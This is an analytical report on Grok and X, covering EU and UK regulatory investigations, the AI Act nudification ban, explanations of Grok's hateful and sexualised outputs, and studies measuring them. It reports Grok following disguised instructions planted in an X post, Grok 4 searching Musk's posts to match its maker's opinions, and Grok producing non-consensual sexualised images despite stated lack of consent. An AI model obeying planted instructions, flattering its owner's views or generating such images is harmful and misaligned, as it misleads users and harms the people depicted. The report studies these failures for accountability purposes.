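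This view also avoids the argument about authorship, because a regulator can ask whether X tested the image editor without deciding whether the user, X or xAI made a particular picture. Canada's privacy commissioner took a similar approach, saying in preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

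### What EU law requires before a launch

The DSA has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Under Article 34, such a platform must look for "systemic risks" that come from the design of its service "and its related systems", or from how people use them. The article lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
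- harm to elections, public debate or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

The platform has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how its algorithms, moderation and terms of service affect that risk. This includes risks from lawful material, since an image edited to show someone in a bikini can add to the risk of gender-based violence even if it breaks no criminal law.

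The platform must do this at least once a year and before it deploys any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that the platform has found. It lists examples, such as redesigning a feature or testing an algorithm, but lets the company choose. The company must also consider how its measures affect users' rights, so it can't block everything that might cause trouble. Independent auditors check its work every year.

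If X had followed these steps for image editing in November 2025, it would have started with the obvious misuse, undressing people without their consent. It would then have noted that its version was more dangerous than a private app because @grok published each picture in the thread. X could have blocked edits that remove real people's clothes, sent the results privately, or tried the feature on a few thousand users first. It announced a version of the block on 14 January.

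The procedure fits the antisemitic posts of July 2025 less well. They followed a software update, and it isn't clear that an update to an existing feature counts as deploying a new function. If every change to the system prompt counted, xAI would need a formal assessment each time it reworded a sentence. An automatic test before each update would be more practical, and X could adopt one as an Article 35 measure.

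The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has shown that it will act against features as well as posts. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA, partly because endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The finding did not require any individual video to be illegal. TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless".

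### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its platform, including the spread of illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also investigating whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before deploying those functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

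Officials would probably find it easier to prove that X skipped the report than that its precautions were poor. They would have to judge how good the precautions should have been, but for the report they need to show only that it never arrived and that X should have expected Grok to have a critical impact. X could reply that nobody expected the January surge, but the group already sold a tool for explicit images, which makes that argument hard to defend.

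Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA as the legal basis for the investigation. The Commission could impose measures during the investigation if X makes no significant changes, or accept commitments from X to fix the problems. It also extended an investigation, opened in December 2023, into how X recommends posts.

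If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI, and X with it, a week after the Grok case began, so the maximum fine would be far higher if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover rather than X's alone.

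The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for selling blue checkmarks in a way that misled users about who was verified, keeping an inadequate archive of its adverts, and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The Grok case was separate and was still undecided a year later.

### What X's risk reports left out

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the legal scholar Vergnolle summarised a forthcoming study of how X had applied the systemic risk rules. X had produced three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok.

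Some of those omissions are excusable. @grok only began answering public posts in March 2025, so the earlier reports could not have assessed those replies. The latest report was probably finished before image editing was added that December. Annual reports will often miss features that launch between them, so the duty to assess before launch is especially important here.

Vergnolle also found that one report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", because X considered its controls sufficient. X may have meant that the risk was low after accounting for its safeguards. That is a normal way to rate risk, but the rating is reliable only if the safeguards are effective, and X had not assessed Grok's.

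She attributes part of the problem to a narrow idea of child protection. X's reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages and limiting what minors could access. Those measures do not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else gives to @grok.

### Whether Grok is part of X

X might defend its reports by arguing that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and distinguished three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X should have assessed it either way.

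Article 34 covers both of those labels, so the choice between them makes little difference. X would escape the duty only if neither applied to Grok. That seems very hard to argue for the @grok account, which reads threads on X, posts there and follows X's terms of service. The case for excluding the separate Grok app is stronger, because people can use it without visiting X. But they can also post its images on X, and X would have to assess that risk however the images were made.

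The Commission may avoid the dispute by focusing its case on "deployments of Grok's functionalities into its platform", meaning what X added to its own service. It could rule against X on that basis without classifying Grok as a whole.

Vergnolle thinks that would be a missed opportunity. She asks how effective self-assessment can be if platforms decide for themselves which services to include, and wants the Commission to set clear limits on what they can leave out. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because a company that doesn't want to examine a risky feature can call it somebody else's product or decide that its impact won't be "critical".

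The Commission has in effect said that it can punish a company for a bad assessment. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and likely scam adverts were on Facebook and Instagram, including adverts with AI-generated fakes of public figures. It also found evidence that Meta had failed to learn from experience over four annual reports. The same reasoning could apply to a company that left its own AI account out of its assessment after that account had praised Hitler.

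But the scam adverts had been seen billions of times by then. A threat of punishment helps people only if it makes companies more honest before they launch, and so far there isn't much evidence that it does. It would help if the DSA listed features that always need a report, such as any tool that edits photographs of real people and publishes the result. Companies would then have less room to decide that a launch wasn't important enough to need one.

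### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) covers X's duties to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, to protect UK users from both, and to deal with reports and complaints. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

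Ofcom is also asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making "significant changes" to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). This requirement is the closest British equivalent of the EU's duty to assess before launch, and it may be broader, because a change can be significant without having a critical impact on risk. A software update like the one in July 2025 might count as a significant change.

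On 3 February Ofcom explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content cover AI images that users can share with each other on the service or that appear in search results. If a chatbot makes an image for one person without searching the web, the Act applies only if the image is pornographic, and the provider must then check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore examine how an illegal image spread on X, but not why xAI's app had generated it.

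That is a large gap for anyone who wants to control the product itself. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, may partly fill it with its own investigation into X and xAI, opened the same day. It is looking at how they developed Grok and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that Ofcom planned its own tests of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the related reports and complaints, setting aside the duties on children without deciding whether X had broken them. It had found that some users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X, and X had fixed this. Ofcom noted that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. Punto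 Informatico adds that the company blocked pornography in the Grok app for UK internet addresses, but that users can get around the block with a VPN.

Ofcom's October update contains no finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, though some coverage could give that impression. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions such findings but credits them to Reuters. The likely source is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot a series of prompts, and it sometimes made the images even after they had warned it that the subjects did not consent.

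The Reuters test is good evidence for controlling products before launch, because nine people with no special access found the fault by asking for the images. xAI could have run the same test before it released the tool, or at least before X announced the restrictions.

Ofcom's investigation was still open at the start of December, and Ofcom had published neither a provisional nor a final decision.

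### Rules aimed at the tool

Lawmakers can also skip the risk assessment and ban a capability. The EU did this for nudification by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. It separately covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

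Nobody may sell an AI system in the EU for making such images, or use one to make them. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies also may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. That rule matters most for Grok, which has many other uses. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures.

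The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that Parliament had proposed to exempt systems with "effective" safety measures. "Reasonable" sounds easier to satisfy. A company could argue that its filter was reasonable even though determined users sometimes got past it, much as xAI argues in its lawsuit against a user. That argument would be harder to make for a filter that fails when a user openly states that the person hasn't consented.

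The ban might not have stopped most of what @grok posted in January. A picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't normally show her intimate parts, and she may not be doing anything sexual. Unless courts interpret the ban broadly, a tool that edits pictures of strangers to put them in swimwear could remain legal. The DSA's risk rules are vaguer but better suited to this problem because they also cover harm from legal images.

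Enforcement is another difficulty. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the ban may work better on X than on these sites, because X has advertisers and a large European audience to lose, while the sites have little business besides nudification.

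UK ministers have promised to look at the gap that leaves standalone Grok's images outside Ofcom's remit. In early December 2025, before the image surge, the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that the government would consider how to regulate chatbots. Ofcom said in February that it was supporting this work, but that any new powers were a matter for government and Parliament. A reform would change little for @grok's public posts, since X already has duties about illegal content on its platform. It would matter more for images that people make in the private app and post elsewhere.

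### Investigations that outlast the harm

Critics often complain that these investigations take so long that the company has little reason to fear them. By early December, Ofcom had been investigating X for almost eleven months. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam adverts more than two and a half years later. By contrast, most of the January images appeared within about two weeks.

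Ofcom replied in February that such investigations typically take months because it must give a company a full chance to respond, and that a fair process makes its decisions "stick". This is a reasonable answer for fines, because a court could overturn a rushed fine and X would then have lost nothing.

An investigation can also have effects before it ends. X announced its restrictions on Grok two days after Ofcom opened its case, and fixed its age checks after Ofcom complained about them. But India, the press and X's own users were also pressuring the company in January, so the restrictions can't be attributed to Ofcom alone.

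Stopping the harm during an investigation is harder, and Ofcom accepts that its powers to do so are weak. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that an interim court order requires about as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). Griffiths suggests that Ofcom should be able to apply for an interim order in urgent cases when it has grounds to suspect a breach. Because courts are slow even then, Griffiths also raises the idea of letting Ofcom itself order a company to take temporary action.

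That last power would suit the January images well, because an order to switch off one image tool for two weeks would do users very little harm, even if Ofcom turned out to be mistaken. Blocking all of X on suspicion would cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek such blocks routinely.

### What the people in the images get

Neither investigation does much for a woman whose picture @grok has already altered. Any fine goes to public funds. Ofcom advises people worried about intimate images to report them to the platform and contact a support service, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline for adults or Report Remove for under-18s. Its investigation still covers X's duties on reports and complaints, so it could find that X handled such reports badly, but it doesn't decide individual complaints.

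EU law offers a little more. Article 54 of the DSA lets users of a service seek compensation for damage they suffer from a breach of the Act. If the Commission found that X had failed to assess Grok, such a claim would be easier. But the woman would still have to prove that a proper assessment would have prevented her picture, and if she had never used X, she might not qualify.

Some targets have gone to court without waiting for a regulator. Jess Asato, a British MP, had campaigned against AI pornography before Grok allegedly made sexualised images and an abusive video of her. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that she wants xAI to delete the material and prevent Grok from making more. xAI's parent group is contesting her suit. Her case relies on privacy law, but a court order to prevent new images would require the kind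 of safeguard that X's critics wanted before launch.

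## Who determines what the account says: the user, the model or the company's instructions

People who blame the prompting user and people who blame the company disagree partly about what caused the post. Every post has three causes. The request and the thread above it supply the subject and often the tone. The trained model makes some answers likely and others very unlikely. The operator's instructions and filters push the model towards certain answers and can block a post before it appears. Since all three contribute, it helps to ask which of them would have had to be different to prevent the post.

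xAI trains the model and writes the instructions, so two of the three causes are in the company's hands. It still matters which of the two went wrong. xAI can delete a bad instruction in minutes, but a model that readily praises Hitler reflects months of decisions about training.

The thread can also include people who never tagged @grok, and Grok can search X for posts from outside the thread. Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* describes a trick from February 2025, in which an X user posted a nonsense word together with disguised instructions. When someone later used that word in a question, Grok found the post, followed the instructions and answered with a haiku praising a website. A stranger could presumably use the same trick to make Grok post an insult that the person asking the question did not expect.

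### The South Africa replies of May 2025

Grok's "white genocide" replies are the easiest case to explain, because the users' questions had nothing to do with South Africa. One example in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* is a question about why business software is hard to replace.

According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone bypassed its review process and changed the account's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person, release the wording of the change or explain how it had got past the reviewers.

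DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes part of the reported instruction, which applied "even if the query is unrelated". This fits what users saw. xAI also blamed the change for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. That explanation is harder to accept without the instruction's full text, because an instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously affect an answer about the Holocaust.

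Users can't have caused replies on a subject they hadn't raised, and xAI didn't blame the model, which leaves the instructions. Whether the change was "unauthorised" matters inside xAI, but to everyone else it still came from the operator. It also wasn't the first such change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025, users found that the system prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee that time too.

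In May, @grok posted a reply to a user with the explanation that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. This is not independent evidence, because a model can generate a plausible story about itself from its maker's statements and the news, whether or not it is true.

### The code change of July 2025

xAI explained the antisemitic posts of July 2025 in much more detail. According to its July statement, it normally tests a new model by itself, then connects the model to the @grok account and tests the whole system, including the system prompt, against the range of people who use X. The fault was in neither the model nor the usual prompt. The update that ran for 16 hours from the night of 7 July had changed code that runs before the model receives a request, and that code began adding a block of old instructions that xAI had retired. xAI didn't say whether this update had gone through the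 usual tests.

To find the harmful lines, staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see when the fault disappears. They blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

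xAI concluded that these lines made the account put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. Besides deleting the block and retesting, it restructured the system.

According to this explanation, a neo-Nazi wrote a hateful post and an instruction to match the tone of the thread made @grok join in, so both the user and the instructions contributed. Musk emphasised the users' part, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, and a rule about matching tone doesn't explain those very well.

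Outsiders first suspected a different instruction. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added a line to the published prompt saying that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated. NPR linked the posts to this line, which xAI removed on the Tuesday they caused an outcry. Willison also suspected it until xAI blamed the other block. xAI restored the line on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. No comparable outbreak seems to have followed, which suggests that the line wasn't enough to cause the posts by itself. It could still have made them worse when combined with the old block, and xAI published no tests with and without the line that would rule this out.

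Neither explanation accounts for how bad the posts were. None of the three lines blamed for them mentions Jews or Hitler, and a person given the same instructions could easily be blunt and engaging without recommending a second Holocaust. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt had triggered the behaviour, this suggested a looser approach to safety in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers initially train these models on unfiltered text from the internet.

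The instructions are still the best explanation of why the posts began that night, since X had plenty of antisemitic users the day before. The model probably explains why such ordinary instructions had such an extreme effect. Bicking's claim would be easy to test by giving several rival models the same instructions and threads, but nobody seems to have published this test.

### A habit that nobody asked for

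Sometimes the model does something neither the user nor the operator requested. On 15 July 2025, xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject in order to match its answer to theirs. Willison had seen it search Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Palestine.

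xAI responded with another instruction. As Willison recorded, the new line required that answers "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Copying Musk's opinions doesn't break X's rules, but the episode shows that a company's model can surprise the company. That is some defence against a charge that xAI intended a particular post. It doesn't shift any blame to the user, who had only asked for an opinion.

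### What published prompts let outsiders check

xAI did start publishing its prompts, and SpaceXAI's GitHub page keeps a history of the changes. When The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* compared major AI companies in May 2025, it found only one other, Anthropic, that did the same.

Publishing Grok's instructions lets outsiders connect a change in its answers to a change in those instructions. In July 2025, users complained that @grok had moved to the political right, and Fortune could point to a new instruction for Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.

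The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates to the instructions had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The Times also tested a business version of Grok without these instructions, which gave much more neutral answers.

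This test is some of the best evidence that the instructions matter, because the users' questions stayed the same throughout. It also shows that xAI can't control the model's answers precisely. The test covered political opinions, not posts that break rules, and it left out the hostile threads in which @grok often replies.

The company can also change an answer overnight. Musk disliked Grok's reply that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation and promised to "fix that by morning", KRWG (2025) reported. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. A company that can do this will find it hard to argue that it cannot control the account's other answers.

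Outsiders can't confirm, though, that published prompts match what the model receives, and in July the public copy was missing a line. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever the live prompt changes. Automatic updates would have helped with ordinary edits, but they might not have caught the July fault, because separate code added the old block.

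The public copy offers some support for xAI's claim that the block, which reappeared in July, was old and that staff had not written it that week. The first prompt xAI published, in May, described the account as "extremely skeptical", and so did that block.

Even a perfect copy of the prompt would leave out most of what outsiders need, including how xAI trained the model, which posts Grok found in a search, and whether a filter checked the reply. These omissions matter more for images than for political opinions, because whether Grok refuses an edit may depend on a filter that isn't in the prompt.

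### How @grok behaves in ordinary threads

Toxic replies are rarer in the @GROKSET data than @grok's scandals might suggest. Migliarini and colleagues used software to check for toxic language in the account's replies in 182,707 threads from March to October 2025. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%. Of these, it classed 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It found no threats or attacks on anyone's identity.

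Three annotators then read the flagged replies to see what had led to them. The account was rarely toxic unless a user had encouraged it, usually by asking for a persona or setting a hostile tone. When people tried to provoke it with silly or baiting questions, it tended to deflect them with a joke. Someone who blames users could reasonably cite these findings.

But the finding of no identity attacks is suspect, because the period includes the days when @grok was praising Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, so they treat their toxicity rate as a lower bound. They had also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, so they would have collected only about 400 from the 16 hours in question even if nobody had deleted anything.

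The software may also have missed some antisemitism, because it mostly flagged replies that scored above a high threshold, and a sneer about a Jewish surname may contain no offensive words. The 0.09% is therefore a fair estimate of how often @grok swears at people but not of how often it breaks the rules on hateful conduct.

It is also unclear whether users caused the swearing. Migliarini and colleagues describe matching a hostile user's tone as a weakness in the model's training, but one of the instructions that xAI blamed for what happened in July was to reflect the tone of the post. xAI called that instruction retired, so it had presumably been in use earlier, perhaps while the researchers were collecting threads. If so, @grok was following xAI's instructions in some of the replies that rude users seem to have provoked. The threads can't settle this because they don't include the instructions.

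### The Delft study of sexualised images

The most careful study of @grok's images comes from Delft University of Technology. Fontana and colleagues took a sample of about 2 million conversations, collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and kept those in which @grok had posted an image. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these conversations.

An AI model labelled whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) and whether @grok's picture complied, which it checked by comparing the images before and after. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users had presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%.

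The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only this question about consent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Fontana and colleagues couldn't verify who anyone was, and a request about "her" doesn't prove that she objected. They used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at disturbing pictures, but another reviewer might have judged some cases differently. When three of them labelled a test sample of 200 conversations, they agreed substantially but not completely.

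The total may also be too low because the AI model missed some cases. The test sample suggested that it missed very few, but only 100 of the 200 conversations in the sample were ones it hadn't flagged. The full data contain about 47,400 unflagged conversations. If one in every hundred of these was a missed case, the true total would be about 470 higher, an increase of almost a third.

Of the confirmed cases, 85.9% targeted one person, and 80.9% of the targets appeared feminine. The study classified 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the AI model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time.

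All of the data come from after X introduced its paywall and technical restrictions in January 2026, so the 1,526 cases got past safeguards already in place. Swimwear, which X had specifically mentioned, featured in only 5.2% of them. Perhaps X had blocked the edits the press was complaining about but not similar ones. The study has no data from before the restrictions, so it can't test this or show whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

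Both sides can use the study's analysis of users. The cases involved 839 people, or 4.2% of those who had asked @grok for an image. A group of 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and nine people for about a fifth. Everyone else had the same tool, so something about these users must explain the difference.

@grok complied with the nine most active users an average of 34 times each in this sample. If X had detected each user's first confirmed case immediately and cut that user off, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) wouldn't have happened. The other 839 were users' first cases, so preventing them would have required @grok to refuse. The 45% may be too low, since some people who appear once in the sample will have made other requests outside it.

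Fontana and colleagues kept only conversations in which @grok had posted an image, so every case they confirmed was one in which it complied. The study therefore can't show how often @grok refused, and its results are not evidence that @grok agrees to every such request.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Refusal rates would be the most useful evidence for dividing responsibility for the images. If users had made 1,600 explicit requests to get those 1,526 pictures, @grok would have had almost no working safeguard. If they had made 150,000, it would have refused about 99% of them, and Musk's argument about determined users would be much stronger. The number of failed attempts before each success would also help show how hard each user had tried.

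The best evidence about a disputed text reply would be a log of the model's full instructions, the posts it processed, its version and any filter's decision. Anyone with such a log could have seen within minutes that @grok was receiving retired instructions in July 2025. xAI presumably has such records, but outsiders don't, and X declined to give the Delft researchers access to data for their study.

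Logs record what the model received, but finding out which part of it made the difference requires rerunning the same request with one thing changed. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose a tester ran one of the July threads 100 times with the old instructions and 100 times without them. If @grok praised Hitler in 40 of the first 100 runs and none of the second, the instructions made the difference. If it did so about as often in both, the cause would be the thread or the model, and the tester could try to tell which by swapping in a rival model or removing the users' antisemitic posts. xAI says it reran the July threads after its fix, but it hasn't published how many it tested or how often the bad replies came back.

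None of these tests would show what the company meant its product to do. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (November 2026) reported that two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images. If internal design documents support the allegation in that headline, xAI could no longer say that users had extracted nudity from a neutral tool. It could still argue that it had intended the mode for invented people or consenting adults, and the documents might show whether anyone had planned how to distinguish them from real people who had not consented.

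## Whether a company can police its own AI account

The company's own records hold most of the evidence about why @grok posted something. The same corporate group writes the X Rules, runs the account, earns money from its use and decides complaints about it. This is a conflict of interest, because whoever judges a complaint works for the group that loses if the complaint succeeds. A moderator who finds that @grok broke a rule is also finding that colleagues built something faulty, and someone could later use the records that prove it to sue the moderator's employer.

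### What the company stands to gain or lose

Money is the most obvious motive for leniency. Each public reply advertises Grok, and the image tool helps sell subscriptions. From 1 to 19 January 2026, when outrage over the sexualised images was at its height, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to market research cited in BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). The figure doesn't show that the images caused the rise, but a manager who saw it would have had little commercial reason to act quickly.

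Concern for reputation has less predictable effects. It gives a company good reason to stop its AI account from publishing Nazi posts, but also a reason to say as little as possible about them afterwards. This may be why X and xAI sometimes acted quickly but rarely published how many posts they had deleted or which rules those posts broke.

Musk's personal control is a separate problem, because he can overrule staff regardless of what they think is good for the business. During the January surge, he was sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. DiResta and Szóka point out that he had consented to his picture, but the women had not consented to theirs. Fontana and colleagues later found that Musk was among the people @grok sexualised most often in their data. He may not have minded, but that is little evidence of how other people would feel.

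The company also controls the accounts of people who complain. DiResta and Szóka report that Ashley St. Clair lost her verification badge and her ability to earn money on X shortly after she spoke to the media about Grok's images of her. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but Musk's companies controlled the account that posted the images, her account, and the process for complaining about either.

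### The case for self-policing

The best argument for letting a company police its own AI account is that it can find and fix what made the model break the rules. In July 2025, xAI took only days to trace Grok's antisemitic posts to a block of retired instructions. A regulator could have ordered X to delete the posts, but would have needed much longer to find those instructions in xAI's code.

The company can also see requests that fail. If hundreds of people start using a new slang word to get around a filter, staff can block it the same afternoon, before outsiders notice a pattern.

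Mistakes can also cost the company money. In its filing to sell shares, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Advertisers can leave X, and Apple and Google can remove its app from their stores.

There is some evidence that a company will police its own AI account under outside pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and several other governments complained or opened investigations. X restricted the image tool after this pressure had begun, about two weeks into the surge. The share of revealing images in @grok's output fell sharply around the same time. DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and sustained public outrage for whatever change there was.

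Other kinds of pressure were weaker. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps, but neither had responded by 29 January. DiResta and Szóka suggest that the companies may have been reluctant to ban apps with so many legitimate uses, or afraid that Musk would sue. The legal risk is also small for a company of this size, since €460 million is about 0.04% of the $1.25 trillion reported for SpaceX's deal with xAI. A large EU fine could increase that risk.

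Google reacted faster to a less serious problem. DiResta and Szóka recall that when Google's Gemini model generated pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, the company switched off the image feature until it had a fix. The pictures were silly and legal, but they embarrassed Google.

xAI's own record suggests that embarrassment matters. It shut off text replies within a day in July 2025, when praise of Hitler was doing it no good. It took two weeks to restrict the image tool in January, when the tool was attracting a great deal of use. Two episodes can't establish a pattern, and the faults differed in kind. Still, self-policing seems most reliable when the owner dislikes the posts as much as everyone else does.

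### Safety staff, paying users and refused data

Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post. Vergnolle, who cites the report but qualifies the figure with "supposedly", finds such a small team hard to reconcile with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

The number of users per employee is a crude measure, because one good filter can check every reply. A better comparison is with xAI's May 2025 promise to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Other employees may have done this work. But in July 2025, staff didn't notice the bad replies until the morning after the faulty update.

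The decision to keep the image tool for paying users is stronger evidence, because X could have taken the safer option of switching the tool off, as Google had done. The paywall reduced the number of images, but it didn't change what the tool would produce, and X was now charging everyone who used it. A company with a conflict of interest would probably choose a measure that brings in money, even if another would reduce abuse further.

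In lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon make the more serious accusation that SpaceX and X Corp. deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. The complaints cite safety instructions to presume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" means a minor. The instruction about "girl" has some justification in a chatbot, since people often call adult women girls, but it is a terrible default for a tool that can undress the person in a photograph.

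The states also challenge xAI's enforcement record. The company had cited its reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material as proof that it acts against offenders. According to Le Fil IA, the states allege that tens of thousands of these reports were incomplete, and that this left the clearing house unable to act in 90% of cases. If that is true, xAI was counting reports that were of little use, and an outsider who had only the total could not have known.

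X has also made independent checks harder. In late 2025 the Delft team asked it for data under Article 40(12) of the DSA, which gives researchers a way to study systemic risks using a platform's public data. X declined, and Fontana and colleagues don't report a reason. To count how often @grok produced abusive images, they instead collected its posts through their own accounts, which they accept probably broke X's rules.

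They found such images throughout the period they studied, despite X's January restrictions. On most days, confirmed cases made up a low single-digit percentage of the conversations in which @grok posted an image, and on one day slightly above 6%. X could have produced a better count from its own records at any time.

### The French criminal investigation

French prosecutors have gone furthest, asking whether Musk wanted the scandal. Their case began in January 2025, before @grok was answering public posts. A French lawmaker had alleged that X's algorithms were biased, and prosecutors first investigated whether someone had manipulated them to enable "foreign interference" (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

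The investigation later grew to cover Grok's sexual deepfakes and its Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026) describes a widely shared post in French in which Grok claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. In later posts, Grok wrote that the reply was wrong and had been deleted.

On 3 February 2026, French officers searched X's Paris offices. Corbet (2026), in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, reported that prosecutors had also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. The two could have explained there how they planned to comply with French law. Musk called the search and summons a "political attack".

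On 17 March the prosecutors alerted the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They suspected that the deepfake controversy "may have been deliberately generated in order to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI, BNN Bloomberg reported. SpaceX, which by then owned both companies, planned to list its shares in June. Petrequin adds that the prosecutors thought X had been "clearly losing momentum".

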